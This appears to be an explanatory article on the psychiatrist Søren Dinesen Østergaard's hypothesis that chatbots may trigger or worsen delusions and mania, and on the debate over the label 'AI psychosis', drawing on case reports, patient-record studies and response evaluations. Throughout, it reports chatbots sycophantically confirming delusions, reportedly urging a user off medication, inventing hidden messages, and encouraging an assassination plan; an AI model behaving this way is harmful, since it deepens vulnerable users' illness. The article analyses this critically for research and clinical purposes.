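# Do chatbots cause psychosis? Søren Dinesen Østergaard's hypothesis and the debate over "AI psychosis"

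## What has Østergaard claimed, and how firmly?

"AI psychosis" is a popular term, not a recognised diagnosis, for losing touch with reality during heavy use of a chatbot. Chatbots are programs such as ChatGPT that answer messages in human-sounding language. Press reports of such cases multiplied in 2025, two years after the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard raised the possibility. Østergaard is a professor at Aarhus University and leads a research unit on mood disorders at the university's hospital. He also uses AI in his own research. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, describes an algorithm that Østergaard's group trained on the records of 24,449 Danish patients to predict who would develop schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

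A few terms are central to the dispute. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) describes it as a group of symptoms, including delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thoughts, and it can occur in several illnesses. A delusion is a false belief held firmly against contrary evidence. It may be grandiose (the person believes they have some special importance), paranoid (that others are plotting against them) or referential (that ordinary words or events carry a hidden message for them). Mania is a state of abnormally raised or irritable mood, with raised energy and self-esteem. It is typical of bipolar disorder and sometimes accompanied by delusions. Vulnerability means a raised risk of psychosis or mania that exists before any chatbot use, whether from illness, family history or another risk factor; "prone to psychosis" means the same. Sycophancy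 is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise and confirm its user. "AI-associated delusions" is a neutral term for delusions that appear or worsen alongside chatbot use, whatever the cause.

People who argue about Østergaard's hypothesis often conflate three claims. The most modest is that chatbots can worsen delusions a person already has. A stronger claim is that they can trigger delusions in a vulnerable person who currently has none. The strongest is that they can produce delusions in someone with little prior vulnerability. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the other two. If a patient with schizophrenia grows more paranoid over weeks of chatting, the chats may have worsened the illness, but it remains unclear whether they would have caused delusions in a healthy student. Until August 2026, Østergaard's published argument concerned the first two claims, which are about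 people who are already ill or vulnerable.

### The 2023 editorial

Østergaard first set out the idea in August 2023, in a *Schizophrenia Bulletin* editorial titled "Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Generate Delusions in Individuals Prone to Psychosis?" The word "generate" makes this a question about triggering delusions, and only in vulnerable people. He later said that he was also concerned about chatbots maintaining delusions, and that at the time his concern rested on speculation. In a 2025 Aarhus University statement, *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he traced it to a "gut feeling" he had after trying ChatGPT and similar programs.

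Østergaard's argument began with the realism of chatbot conversations, which easily give users the impression of a person at the other end even though they know there is only a machine. He suggested that the strain of holding these conflicting beliefs, known as cognitive dissonance, may "fuel delusions in those with increased propensity towards psychosis", a line that Gioino (2026) quotes in *Chatbots are ‘constantly validating everything’ even when you’re suicidal*. He added that few users understand how the programs work, which leaves room for speculation and paranoia. Patients have built the inventions of their day into their delusions for over a century, as the review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* recounts, but unlike a chatbot, a radio or a satellite does not reply to what the patient tells it.

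Østergaard then invented examples of delusions that a clinician might hear. In a paranoid example, the patient believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on them through the chatbot. In a referential one, the patient believes, from the chatbot's choice of words, that it is writing to them personally, with a message they are not allowed to pass on. In a grandiose one, the patient has been up all night with the chatbot and believes that the resulting idea for cutting carbon emissions will save the world: "I have just emailed it to Al Gore." Dolan notes that nobody had verified a real case at that point. Østergaard was asking clinicians to become familiar with the technology so that they would recognise such symptoms if they appeared.

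### Emails, press cases and a mechanism

In August 2025 Østergaard published another editorial on the subject, subtitled "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases", in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica*, another psychiatric journal. Users, relatives and journalists had been writing to him about very long chat sessions in which odd ideas became firm beliefs. Monthly views of the 2023 editorial had risen from about 100 to more than 1,300. The Decoder's *Psychiatrist warns of AI-driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks* reports that he saw a turning point on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update that the company called "noticeably more sycophantic". OpenAI withdrew it three days later.

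The timing is suggestive, but it is weak evidence that the update made more people ill. Page views measure interest, and newspapers were running stories about chatbots and delusions in the same months. The people who wrote to Østergaard were also self-selected, since they already suspected the chatbot.

Dolan recounts a *New York Times* case of a Manhattan accountant who spent up to 16 hours a day with ChatGPT after asking it whether reality is a simulation. ChatGPT reportedly encouraged him to stop his medication and told him he could fly if he fully believed it. Østergaard's university statement cites two cases that ended in deaths. In one, a 35-year-old man believed he had made contact with a conscious being called Juliet through ChatGPT, and then that the company had cut him off from her. In the other, a 56-year-old man came to believe that people around him were conspiring against him,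 and ChatGPT's answers appear to have confirmed this belief. Both men had a history of mental illness, so neither case shows delusions in someone with little vulnerability. Østergaard said these were probably the most extreme cases in the press and stressed that such outcomes are very rare.

The larger change from 2023 was that Østergaard now named sycophancy as the likely cause. In his account, a user prone to psychosis mentions a thought that is slightly unusual, improbable or false, and the chatbot supports it. The user comes back with a somewhat stronger version and gets support again, and over many rounds the thought can drift into an outright delusion. He thought this was made worse because the user is often alone with the program, so no other person corrects the idea, and because people prone to delusions may treat the chatbot as a person and trust it too much. Østergaard called chatbots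 "belief-confirmers". He attributed this tendency to developers tuning the programs on feedback from users, who reward answers that please them.

According to Dolan, Østergaard compared this with Bayesian accounts of psychosis, in which people give too much weight to evidence for a belief and too little to evidence against it. A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 on a strange idea, and takes each reply that agrees with it to be twice as likely if the idea is true as if it is false. Each reply then doubles the odds, so after ten they are about even. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, its replies are no evidence for the idea, and the odds should still be 1 to 1,000.

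Dissonance and sycophancy also suggest different remedies. Any convincing chatbot could produce the dissonance, even if its answers were blunt. If sycophancy causes the harm, a chatbot that disagreed more often should be safer, and researchers can test that.

Østergaard proposed three lines of research. The first is case reports, published with the patient's consent by mental health professionals, who, unlike journalists, can examine the patient and judge the symptoms. The second is long interviews with patients about how their delusions developed, mainly to generate hypotheses about mechanisms. The third is experiments that measure volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity when they talk to chatbots, including chatbots set to agree more or less readily. The experiments come closest to a causal test, but because it would be unethical to try to make volunteers psychotic, researchers would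 have to look for smaller shifts in belief or mood. None of these studies would show how many more people become psychotic because chatbots exist. To find that out, researchers would have to compare chatbot users with similar people who do not use chatbots.

### Mania and a staged conversation

In a further editorial in 2025, Østergaard extended the hypothesis from delusions to mania. He noted that some of the reported cases looked like mania with psychotic symptoms, and argued that reinforcement of false beliefs was probably not the main mechanism there, proposing four others. A chatbot may reinforce elated mood and high self-esteem. It can keep pace with racing thoughts and talkativeness when a human listener would tire. It may also fuel hypersexuality and, because it is available all night, reduce the user's sleep. He likened the overall effect to emotion contagion, in which one person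 catches another's mood. As with delusions, he meant both the onset and the worsening of mania, in people who are prone to bipolar disorder or already have it.

To test this, he opened a new account on the free version of ChatGPT and pretended to be at least hypomanic (hypomania is a milder form of mania). By its third response, ChatGPT was telling him "You've absolutely earned that thrill". It followed his jumps from topic to topic and asked for more. When he described flirting with a waitress during a family dinner, it drafted a suggestive text message to her. It also named his imaginary "astro-crypto" company AETHERIUM and wrote a sales pitch for a currency whose value would respond to the positions of the planets. Østergaard then stopped pretending and asked whether ChatGPT could see the problem. ChatGPT acknowledged it, listed the reinforcement of grandiose thinking among the risks,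 and congratulated him on his point. He wondered whether a chatbot could check its own conversations this way without being prompted.

Østergaard acknowledged that this was a single conversation, that he had started it to prove a point, and that he may have led the chatbot on. He still thought it "more likely than unlikely" that the tone was typical of what people with bipolar disorder would encounter. If he is right, the transcript supports one premise of the hypothesis, that a chatbot will answer an elated user in an elated tone. It cannot support the conclusion that such answers make anyone manic, because the user was a healthy psychiatrist playing a part. The evidence on sleep is weaker still, because Østergaard only inferred that the exchange could have gone on through the night.

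### From "quite certain" to de novo

Østergaard hedged in all three editorials. In the August 2025 one, he wrote "If it is indeed true" before warning of a substantial public health problem. He was less guarded when he told Aarhus University in 2025 that he was "quite certain" of a causal link between chatbots and delusions in people prone to mental illness, but he added that his personal opinion was "quite uninteresting" until researchers had tested the hypothesis. A scientist can believe a hypothesis firmly enough to build a research programme on it and still accept that others don't yet have sufficient reason to believe it.

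People who retell Østergaard's claim tend to leave out the qualification. The Decoder wrote that he believed his early warnings had been confirmed, directly before quoting the sentence that begins with "if". Gioino described him as warning that chatbots are designed to target the most vulnerable. Østergaard's own explanation is that chatbots came to flatter everyone because developers tuned them on users' approval, not that they were designed to target anyone.

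Østergaard went further in public in February 2026, when his group published a review of Danish patient records. He argued in Aarhus University's *New research* that knowledge was still limited but now sufficient to call chatbots "risky" for people with severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. According to the same statement, the study did not establish causation, and Østergaard called a causal link difficult to prove. He relied mostly on examples of delusions that had probably got worse, so he was stating the most modest claim firmly. In March he told Gioino that the mix of constant agreement and long hours with a chatbot "appears to be quite toxic for some users".

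The boldest claim came in August 2026, in a case report that Østergaard wrote with the patient's psychiatrist. They concluded that chatbot-related delusions are real and may arise de novo, meaning in a person with no earlier mental illness, even when little in the person's biology, psychology or social situation predisposes them. They conceded that they did not know what would have happened to this man without ChatGPT. Yet they also wrote that they "fully agree" with the patient, who was sure that he would never have had the delusions otherwise, which is hard to reconcile with that concession. In 2025 Østergaard had kept his conviction separate from the evidence and called the conviction uninteresting, but a similar conviction appears in the case report's discussion section.

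Østergaard's statements concern different people, so they don't simply show him growing more confident in one claim. His firm statement of February 2026 is about people who are already severely ill, and the one of August 2026 is about a man who had never been ill. His firmest direct answer to the question in the title of his 2023 paper, which is about people prone to psychosis, is still the personal opinion he told others not to rely on.

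### Asking for action before proof

In his editorial on mania, Østergaard recommended two precautions to take in the absence of firm evidence. He said that people who know they are vulnerable, because of their own illness or a relative's, should be very careful with chatbots, and that psychiatric services should tell patients and relatives this. He wanted governments to require chatbots to pass thorough "psychological safety tests" before release. He has also urged clinicians to ask patients about their chatbot use and to learn enough about the programs to ask sensibly. By February 2026 he thought there was enough evidence to stop letting companies judge the safety of their own products. He compared the situation with social media, where in his view governments took some 20 years to respond to the harm.

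It is broadly consistent to call a causal link unproven and still demand laws. Whether to take a precaution depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how much of a burden the precaution imposes, and none of these requires proof that the harm is real. Telling someone with schizophrenia to be careful is a small burden, so a modest probability of harm is enough to justify it. Østergaard has defended acting on anecdotal evidence in a similar way, arguing that waiting would probably be a grave mistake, while granting that it is unclear whether chatbots cause psychosis.

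The word "risky" implies a causal claim. If chatbot use accompanies psychosis only because people who are becoming ill chat more, giving up the chatbot would protect nobody. Østergaard's statement of February 2026 is therefore a causal judgement, made with less than full confidence.

Regulation calls for stronger evidence than advice does, because it has greater downsides. Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist whom Gioino interviewed, pointed out that most people who should be in mental health care are not, and that chatbots may have helped many of them. Østergaard's group found patients who used chatbots in possibly constructive ways, to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely. He is sceptical of chatbots as therapists and wants controlled trials as rigorous as those for any other treatment. He therefore asks for trials before accepting a benefit, but acts on case material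 about harm. Medicine treats drugs in much the same way, so the double standard is defensible, but he would need to say what a safety test should measure. Testers could score a chatbot for sycophancy today, but his proposed experiments are still needed to find out whether a lower score would mean fewer delusions.

A warning to people who know they are vulnerable would not protect someone with no illness and no family history, who has no reason to think it applies to them. If Østergaard's de novo claim is right, and such people can develop delusions through a chatbot, only changes to the product or warnings to everyone would protect them. That would strengthen his case for regulation considerably, but the de novo claim is the one for which he has the least evidence.

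## Is "AI psychosis" the right name?

The label "AI psychosis" spread through newspapers and social media in the summer of 2025. In an August explainer for Time, *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis*, Hart (2025) presented it as informal shorthand for cases where chatbots seemed to have triggered or reinforced delusions. The same month, Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, wrote in a thread quoted by Dazed that he had seen 12 people hospitalised that year "after losing touch with reality because of AI". He offered to explain what "AI psychosis" looks like.

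Ashleigh Golden, who teaches psychiatry at Stanford, told The Washington Post that "AI psychosis" is not in any diagnostic manual (reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). She said people had coined the term in response to a real and worrying pattern of chatbots reinforcing delusions. It came without the criteria that let two doctors check that they mean the same thing by a diagnosis, and much of the dispute over the name is about which cases it should cover.

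### Delusions without the rest of psychosis

James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, said "psychosis" may be a misnomer. He told Hart, for the September 2025 Wired article *AI Psychosis Is Rarely Psychosis at All*, that in the chatbot cases "we're talking about predominantly delusions" rather than the full range of psychotic symptoms. He proposed "AI delusional disorder" instead. Delusional disorder is an existing diagnosis for people who have persistent delusions and few or none of the other features of psychosis.

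The reported cases mostly fit his description. Hamilton Morrin, a neuropsychiatrist at King's, and his colleagues reviewed cases reported in the press and found clear signs of delusional beliefs but no hallucinations or disordered thoughts, according to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. The patient in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a 2026 case report by Shah and Morrin, also had delusions without hallucinations, along with disturbed sleep. But press reports may miss some symptoms, because a journalist working from chat logs and relatives' memories can learn what a person believed without learning whether they heard voices.

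MacCabe's objection also depends on a strict definition of psychosis. Hudon and Stip (2025) note in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* that the American Psychiatric Association's manual requires only one of the core symptoms, which are delusions, hallucinations and disorganised speech. By that standard, a person with delusions alone is psychotic, so "psychosis" is imprecise for these cases but not wrong.

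MacCabe's alternative, "delusional disorder," would leave out the mania that can accompany delusions. The man in the case report that Østergaard co-wrote in August 2026 had racing thoughts and an elevated, irritable mood as well as delusions. His final diagnosis was a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms.

MacCabe conceded in Wired that some cases may be full psychotic episodes, but he said that even then there is no evidence of the chatbot affecting any symptom except the delusions. Østergaard's hypothesis about mania contradicts this, because he proposes that chatbots also affect mood and sleep. Neither man has much evidence. Østergaard has his staged conversation, the August 2026 case and some patient records that suggest a possible worsening of mania, but none of these separates a chatbot's effect on mood from the course of the illness. MacCabe is relying on the fact that no such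 effect has been found in a small number of cases that few clinicians have studied closely.

### A cause built into the name

Doctors speak of "amphetamine psychosis" when they think amphetamine caused the psychosis, and "AI psychosis" has the same form. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (2026), Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist in training at the University of California, San Francisco, objected that "AI psychosis" implies a direct cause, when heavy chatbot use might instead be a symptom of the psychosis. He prefers "AI-associated psychosis". Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), including Sarma, used that term even for a patient who had never had psychosis before.

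His worry is justified, because writers do switch between the two meanings. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, an October 2026 study of patient records, uses "AI psychosis" as a category for sorting patients. Psychiatric News' report on the study, *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), changed this to "AI-induced psychosis", although a search of records cannot by itself show what caused the psychosis. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, use the term for psychosis that is either "induced" by AI or "associated" with it, so readers cannot tell which they mean when the term appears later in the paper.

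*Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), which MacCabe co-wrote, uses the term "AI-associated delusions". Taken literally, the term names the symptom that most of the cases share and implies only that it occurred alongside chatbot use. But it can also imply causation, depending on the definition. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) reserves it for persistent false beliefs that are "actively co-constructed and elaborated through sustained AI interaction", which excludes a delusion that merely appeared while someone was using a chatbot. Anyone who uses the term in this sense has already decided that the chatbot helped to build the belief.

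Cautious wording can also mislead. If chatbots do cause some of these episodes, "associated" understates their role. In *Chatbot psychosis*, Kumari and Otermans (2026) write that the phenomenon "is no longer just a hypothesis" and that long, intense conversations can bring on new delusions. But they base this on media reports and personal stories, which cannot show whether a chatbot caused a delusion or whether it would have appeared anyway.

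Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, warned in Wired that naming a condition too early can lead people to treat ordinary struggles as an illness and to blame the technology before anyone has shown that it is the cause. The article gives the example of bipolar disorder in children. Diagnoses surged around the turn of the century, critics objected that doctors were treating difficult but normal behaviour as a disease, and psychiatrists later backtracked. The comparison fits a formal diagnosis better than a press label, because a diagnosis can lead doctors to medicate a child. Vasan accepted that an official name could help patients get suitable care if researchers establish a causal link, but thought the risks were greater for now.

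### Radio, television and a machine that answers

Patients have long believed that radio, television or online platforms were sending them personal messages, and psychiatrists did not need a "television psychosis" to describe this. Carlbring and Andersson (2025) argue in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* that the chatbot reports are a contemporary form of a familiar illness, citing such cases and delusions that drew on books, films and music. Augustin and colleagues cite one explanation, that people use the technology of their time to account for experiences they cannot understand. If that is all that is happening, "AI" describes the theme of the delusion and does not belong in the name of the illness.

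But a chatbot does reply to its users. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, pointed out in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026) that he can convincingly tell a patient that the television is not talking to them, but cannot say that about a chatbot. Someone who thinks that ChatGPT is replying to them is right, and may be wrong only about what the replies mean.

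A chatbot can also add details to the belief, whereas someone watching television has to supply them all himself. Augustin and colleagues describe a user who asked ChatGPT to check a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages. ChatGPT complimented him on his eye and agreed that the receipt needed "a full forensic-textual glyph analysis". It then reportedly found references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil.

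Hudon and Stip give the chatbot a smaller role. They compare the user and chatbot to people in a *folie à deux*, a delusion that two people share, with the chatbot as a "passive reinforcing partner". "Passive" seems too weak for the receipt, where the user brought the suspicion and ChatGPT supplied most of the content. The comparison is still useful because it shows that psychiatrists knew of delusions with two contributors long before chatbots existed.

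The remaining disagreement is narrow. Carlbring and Andersson accept that interactivity increases the risk, because a chatbot can easily go along with a delusion. Augustin and colleagues suggest that delusions about technology may be giving way to delusions that people build with it, but they leave open whether this is a new mechanism or a stronger version of an old one. A new mechanism might justify a new name, whereas a stronger version of an old one would give doctors a reason to ask patients about their chatbots but wouldn't require a new term.

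### One label for unlike cases

Torous complains that people apply the label whenever AI is involved. He describes two imaginary patients. One is developing schizophrenia and comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. This person would probably develop schizophrenia even without the chatbot. The other has been managing a mental illness well until a romance with a chatbot keeps them up all night and away from other people. Giving up the chatbot could help this patient a great deal, yet both cases would appear in headlines as "AI psychosis". Torous adds that if AI really has induced psychosis in some people, their stories are getting lost among the rest. He and his colleagues would sort cases by the role the chatbot played.

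The "AI" in "AI psychosis" is also imprecise. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, a 2026 review, separates delusions involving chatbots from those about the algorithms that choose what people see online. Delusions about algorithms tend to concern surveillance. For example, some patients believe that a social media platform is reading their thoughts or selecting posts to harass them. Kumari and Otermans's title uses "chatbot psychosis", which at least excludes delusions about algorithms.

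One defence of the label is that psychiatry already uses many broad terms, including "psychosis", and researchers can draw distinctions within them. In the October 2026 records study, raters put 28 patients under "AI psychosis", another 28 under "AI-related psychotic content" and 17 under neutral use, and they agreed 86.1% of the time. Trained readers can evidently apply the label fairly consistently once they have a definition, but their agreement does not show that the 28 people in the "AI psychosis" group had the same illness. The most common diagnosis in that group, in eight cases, was "unspecified psychosis".

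### The case for keeping it

Sakata told Wired that the label is useful shorthand for a real phenomenon, though he granted that it can mislead. Futurism's *Chatbot on the Brain* defends the label more strongly, arguing that a shared name, even a slightly wrong one, helped people identify the problem and raise the alarm when little research existed.

Publicity does seem to help. The Danish patient in the August 2026 report mentioned ChatGPT when he arrived at hospital, but the staff did not pursue it. About six months after his discharge, he read a newspaper article on delusions and chatbots and contacted the journalist with his own story. He presumably recognised himself in the description of other people's experiences, which the article could have given under another name.

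Hudon and Stip would keep the term under stricter conditions. They use it "strictly as a descriptive and heuristic label", propose no new diagnosis and say that they make no causal claims. Yet later in the paper they describe AI psychosis as a stress reaction "precipitated by" long or emotionally charged conversations with AI, and they call some features of the technology "potentially pathogenic", meaning capable of causing disease. They offer these ideas as hypotheses, but a purely descriptive term should not include a hypothesis about causes. If two psychiatrists slip into causal language after disclaiming it, newspaper readers will probably also take the term to imply a cause.

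"AI psychosis" works well enough as shorthand among people who already know the cases, but a patient's family may conclude from it that taking away the phone will cure the illness. In Torous's example, where the patient is developing schizophrenia, that mistake could delay treatment. "AI-associated delusions", taken literally, avoids most of these problems, provided that doctors name mania separately when they find it.

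### Østergaard's own wording

Østergaard avoids much of this dispute by writing about symptoms. He uses "delusions" in the titles of his 2023 editorial and *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (2025), and the August 2026 case report uses "AI chatbot-related delusions". He has objected to the loose use of psychiatric terms before. In a 2023 paper cited by Carlbring and Andersson, he and K. L. Nielbo argued against calling a program's false answers "hallucinations", a usage that critics consider imprecise and stigmatising.

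"Delusions" is a narrower claim than "psychosis". Østergaard has to show that false beliefs formed or hardened, but not that patients had hallucinations or disordered thinking. However, the word leaves out some of the harms he suspects. According to Aarhus University's summary, his group's study of patient records mainly showed worsened delusions, but also possible worsening of mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

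The word "related" doesn't imply a cause, but Østergaard makes causal claims when he asks whether chatbots "generate" delusions or suggests that they "fuel" them. He therefore needs the same evidence as someone who writes "AI-induced psychosis", at least for the delusions.

Neutral names will also become less informative as more people use chatbots. MacCabe expects that most people with delusions will eventually have discussed them with one, and Augustin and colleagues already put OpenAI's weekly users at over 800 million. If 80 of 100 people who come to a clinic with new delusions have discussed them with a chatbot, all 80 cases are "AI-associated", even if the chatbots made no difference to any of them. MacCabe asked in Wired at what point a delusion becomes an "AI delusion". The answer depends on what would have happened to the belief without the chatbot, which clinicians can't determine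 from the patient's symptoms or the hours spent chatting.

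## Do chatbots cause psychosis, amplify it or merely accompany it?

Whether a chatbot caused someone's psychosis depends on what would have happened to the same person without it. If the person would have stayed well, the chatbot set off the episode. If the episode would have come anyway but later, the chatbot brought it forward, and if it would have been milder, the chatbot made it worse. All three are causal effects. If the illness would have run the same course, the chatbot merely accompanied it.

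Heavy chatbot use can be a result of the illness. Sarma told UCSF Magazine about a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania and do not cause it. Similarly, people who are becoming psychotic may use chatbots more and talk to them about their delusions.

There is some evidence for this reverse causation. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, analysed survey answers from 952 Americans aged 18 to 25. Those who scored high on a screening questionnaire for psychosis risk were no more likely than the others to have tried a chatbot. But among those who had tried one, 22% of the high scorers used chatbots several times a day, compared with 10% of the rest. Participants were surveyed at only one point in time, so early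 symptoms may have led people to use chatbots more, chatbots may have brought on symptoms, or something else, such as loneliness, may have caused both.

People in a first episode of psychosis often use search engines to ask about their strange new experiences, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026), and chatbots can now take the place of search engines. Julia Sheffield, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, told Psychiatric News that people at this stage are "hungry for answers". If they turned to chatbots for those answers, they would be using them heavily before being diagnosed, even if the chatbots had no part in starting the illness.

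Even if illness leads people to use chatbots more, the chatbots could still harm them. Olisaeloka and colleagues find it equally plausible that a vulnerability leads to intensive chatbot use, which then makes the illness worse. A chatbot that agrees with a delusion might well strengthen it.

### A trigger is still a cause

UCSF Magazine answers "Probably not" to its own headline question of whether AI can cause psychosis. Sarma considers it unlikely that a chatbot would trigger psychosis or mania in someone with no risk factors, but he allows that it may make an episode worse or bring it on earlier.

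Part of the dispute is about whether to use the word "cause" when the person was already at risk. A peanut causes an allergic reaction only in someone with an allergy, but it is still a cause, because the reaction would not have happened without it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that triggers psychosis in a vulnerable person has caused that episode. In 2023 Østergaard asked about vulnerable people, so Sarma's doubt does not contradict him.

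Psychiatrists usually explain psychosis by a combination of vulnerability and stress. The more vulnerable someone is, the less stress it takes to make them ill. The scoping review suggests that chatbots may add to the stress by disturbing sleep and drawing people away from others. Olisaeloka and colleagues reject the idea of AI as "a single causal agent", which does not rule out a chatbot being one of several causes.

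Lost sleep makes it harder to judge whether someone would have become psychotic without the chatbot. Torous told the Harvard Gazette that even when the chatbot seems to have brought on new symptoms, people have often stayed up all night and isolated themselves, which can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. The chatbot made little difference if that person would otherwise have stayed up playing a video game. But if nothing else would have kept them awake, it may have been decisive, even if it never agreed with a delusion.

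Even if researchers agreed on what "cause" means, they would still not know how many episodes would have been milder, started later or not happened at all without chatbots, or whether chatbots ever produce psychosis in people with little vulnerability to it.

### Four roles for the chatbot

Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and Torous proposed a way of sorting the cases in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. Torous's Division of Digital Psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gives their definitions of four roles:

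- A **catalyst** brings on new symptoms in a previously healthy person. A possible example is a father whose question about the number pi led to more than 300 hours with a chatbot and delusions about mathematical formulas that could alter reality. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe what appears to be the same man as having no earlier psychiatric diagnosis.
- An **amplifier** worsens symptoms that are already present. An Australian woman in the early stages of psychosis got worse when a chatbot validated her distorted beliefs.
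- A **co-author** helps to develop a harmful story. In 2021 a British teenager, Jaswant Singh Chail, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the queen. He had told his chatbot companion that he was an assassin, and it had encouraged his plan.
- An **object** is what the delusion is about, as it was for the man who believed that he had met a conscious being called Juliet in ChatGPT.

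Only "catalyst" and "amplifier" directly describe the chatbot's effect on the illness. A chatbot can be the object of a delusion without affecting it, and one chatbot can play several roles for the same person. The man who believed in Juliet already had a history of mental illness, so ChatGPT may have been both the object of his delusion and an amplifier of his illness.

The definition of "catalyst" also varies. In the Harvard Gazette, Torous first defines a catalyst case as one in which the person had no previous psychotic illness, but later describes a person who was "not likely to develop the illness". A healthy student whose mother has schizophrenia meets the first condition but perhaps not the second. How rare catalyst cases are depends partly on which definition a psychiatrist uses.

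### How firmly psychiatrists answer

Torous considers catalyst cases "very rare". After reading about "AI psychosis" in the news, he expected a wave of patients, but it never came. He also says his colleagues agree that people are not arriving at hospital saying AI caused their illness. That is weak evidence, because someone who believes a delusion usually doesn't think of it as an illness. His doubts about the press cases are better founded, since reporters may not know of a family history of schizophrenia.

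For their 2026 review in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, Morrin and colleagues collected 20 such cases from the media and found recurring themes of spiritual awakening, conscious AI and romance, according to a summary by Augustin and colleagues. In the preprint, Morrin's team said it was unclear whether chatbots have produced, or can produce, de novo psychosis in people without an existing vulnerability. They acknowledged that nobody could tell which of the people had risk factors beforehand, Managed Healthcare Executive reports. Because those histories are unknown, the cases cannot settle whether de novo psychosis occurs.

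Kumari and Otermans, who regard the hypothesis as borne out, cite the same review but go further than it does. Yet they call for "rigorous testing" and write that nobody knows the scale of the problem because there are no epidemiological studies. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, concludes that such reports cannot establish even that chatbots make psychosis worse.

### A mechanism and a test of one part of it

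Augustin and colleagues propose an "amplification spiral" to explain how a chatbot could strengthen a delusion. It combines three features of chatbots. The first is linguistic alignment, in which the chatbot copies the user's words and style. In a case reported in the press, a man panicked because he could not reach "Xia", his supposed AI partner, and Google's chatbot Gemini switched from its usual long answers to short sentences like his. The second is "hyperpersonalized generation", in which the chatbot makes new material out of the user's history and ideas, as ChatGPT did with the Chinese food receipt. The third is sycophancy, which Østergaard also blames. Each reply gives the user something new to believe, and the user's next message gives the chatbot more material to build on.

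Augustin and colleagues cite evidence for each of the three features separately, including early findings that sycophancy makes people more certain of their beliefs. It is still a hypothesis that the three combine to produce delusions, and that hypothesis doesn't explain why most heavy users stay well. Augustin and colleagues state that no reported case has established a causal relationship.

They expect the spiral to work differently in previously healthy people. They think these users may be more like people who drift into conspiracy theories or cults than people with schizophrenia. If so, the usual risk factors for psychosis may predict poorly who is in danger, and some catalyst cases may not be psychosis in the ordinary sense.

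In a March 2026 study in *JAMA Psychiatry*, Elaine Shen and colleagues tested how ChatGPT responds to psychotic statements. They wrote 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make, such as ones showing suspicion, grandiosity or disorganised thought, and 79 neutral statements of similar length and language. They entered all 158 into three versions of ChatGPT, and two clinicians rated how appropriate the 474 replies were. In the free version, the odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times higher for the psychotic statements, according to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026). In GPT-5 Auto, a newer paid version, they were about nine times higher.

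Odds can make a difference sound larger than it is. If 2 in 100 replies to neutral statements fell short, odds 43 times higher would mean that about 47 in 100 replies to psychotic statements did. That failure rate would still be serious, but it would be about 23 times as high, not 43. Some of the gap also reflects the fact that neutral statements are much easier to answer appropriately than psychotic ones.

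The results support one premise of the mechanism, that ChatGPT often handles psychotic statements badly. They do not show harm, because no patient read the replies. A poor rating does not always mean that ChatGPT endorsed the delusion, because a good reply also has to recognise the psychosis, convey the urgency and point to help. The researchers have not yet measured these elements separately.

Delusions also tend to come up over many messages, and often indirectly. The scoping review describes experiments by Yeung and colleagues in which simulated users became increasingly delusional, and chatbots were especially likely to reinforce delusions that the user only hinted at. This matters most at the start of an illness, when the ideas may still just sound odd. The technology news site 404 Media reports a 2026 test in which researchers in New York and London had an invented user with symptoms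 of psychosis talk to five chatbots. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* notes that simulations of this kind have found that OpenAI's GPT-4o does particularly badly in long conversations, while the later GPT-5.2 Instant is more likely to challenge a delusion. Any danger to patients may therefore depend heavily on which model they use.

### The Danish records

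Patient records bear more directly on the question of harm. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched such records in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, published in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica* in 2026. The records covered 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched more than 10 million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 alternative spellings that ChatGPT had supplied, and found 181 matching notes about 126 patients.

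Two assessors read the notes and agreed that 38 patients had used chatbots in potentially harmful ways. Delusions were the main problem in 11 of them, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. Fewer than five cases mainly involved mania or related states. The team also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways and 20 who had used them for practical tasks.

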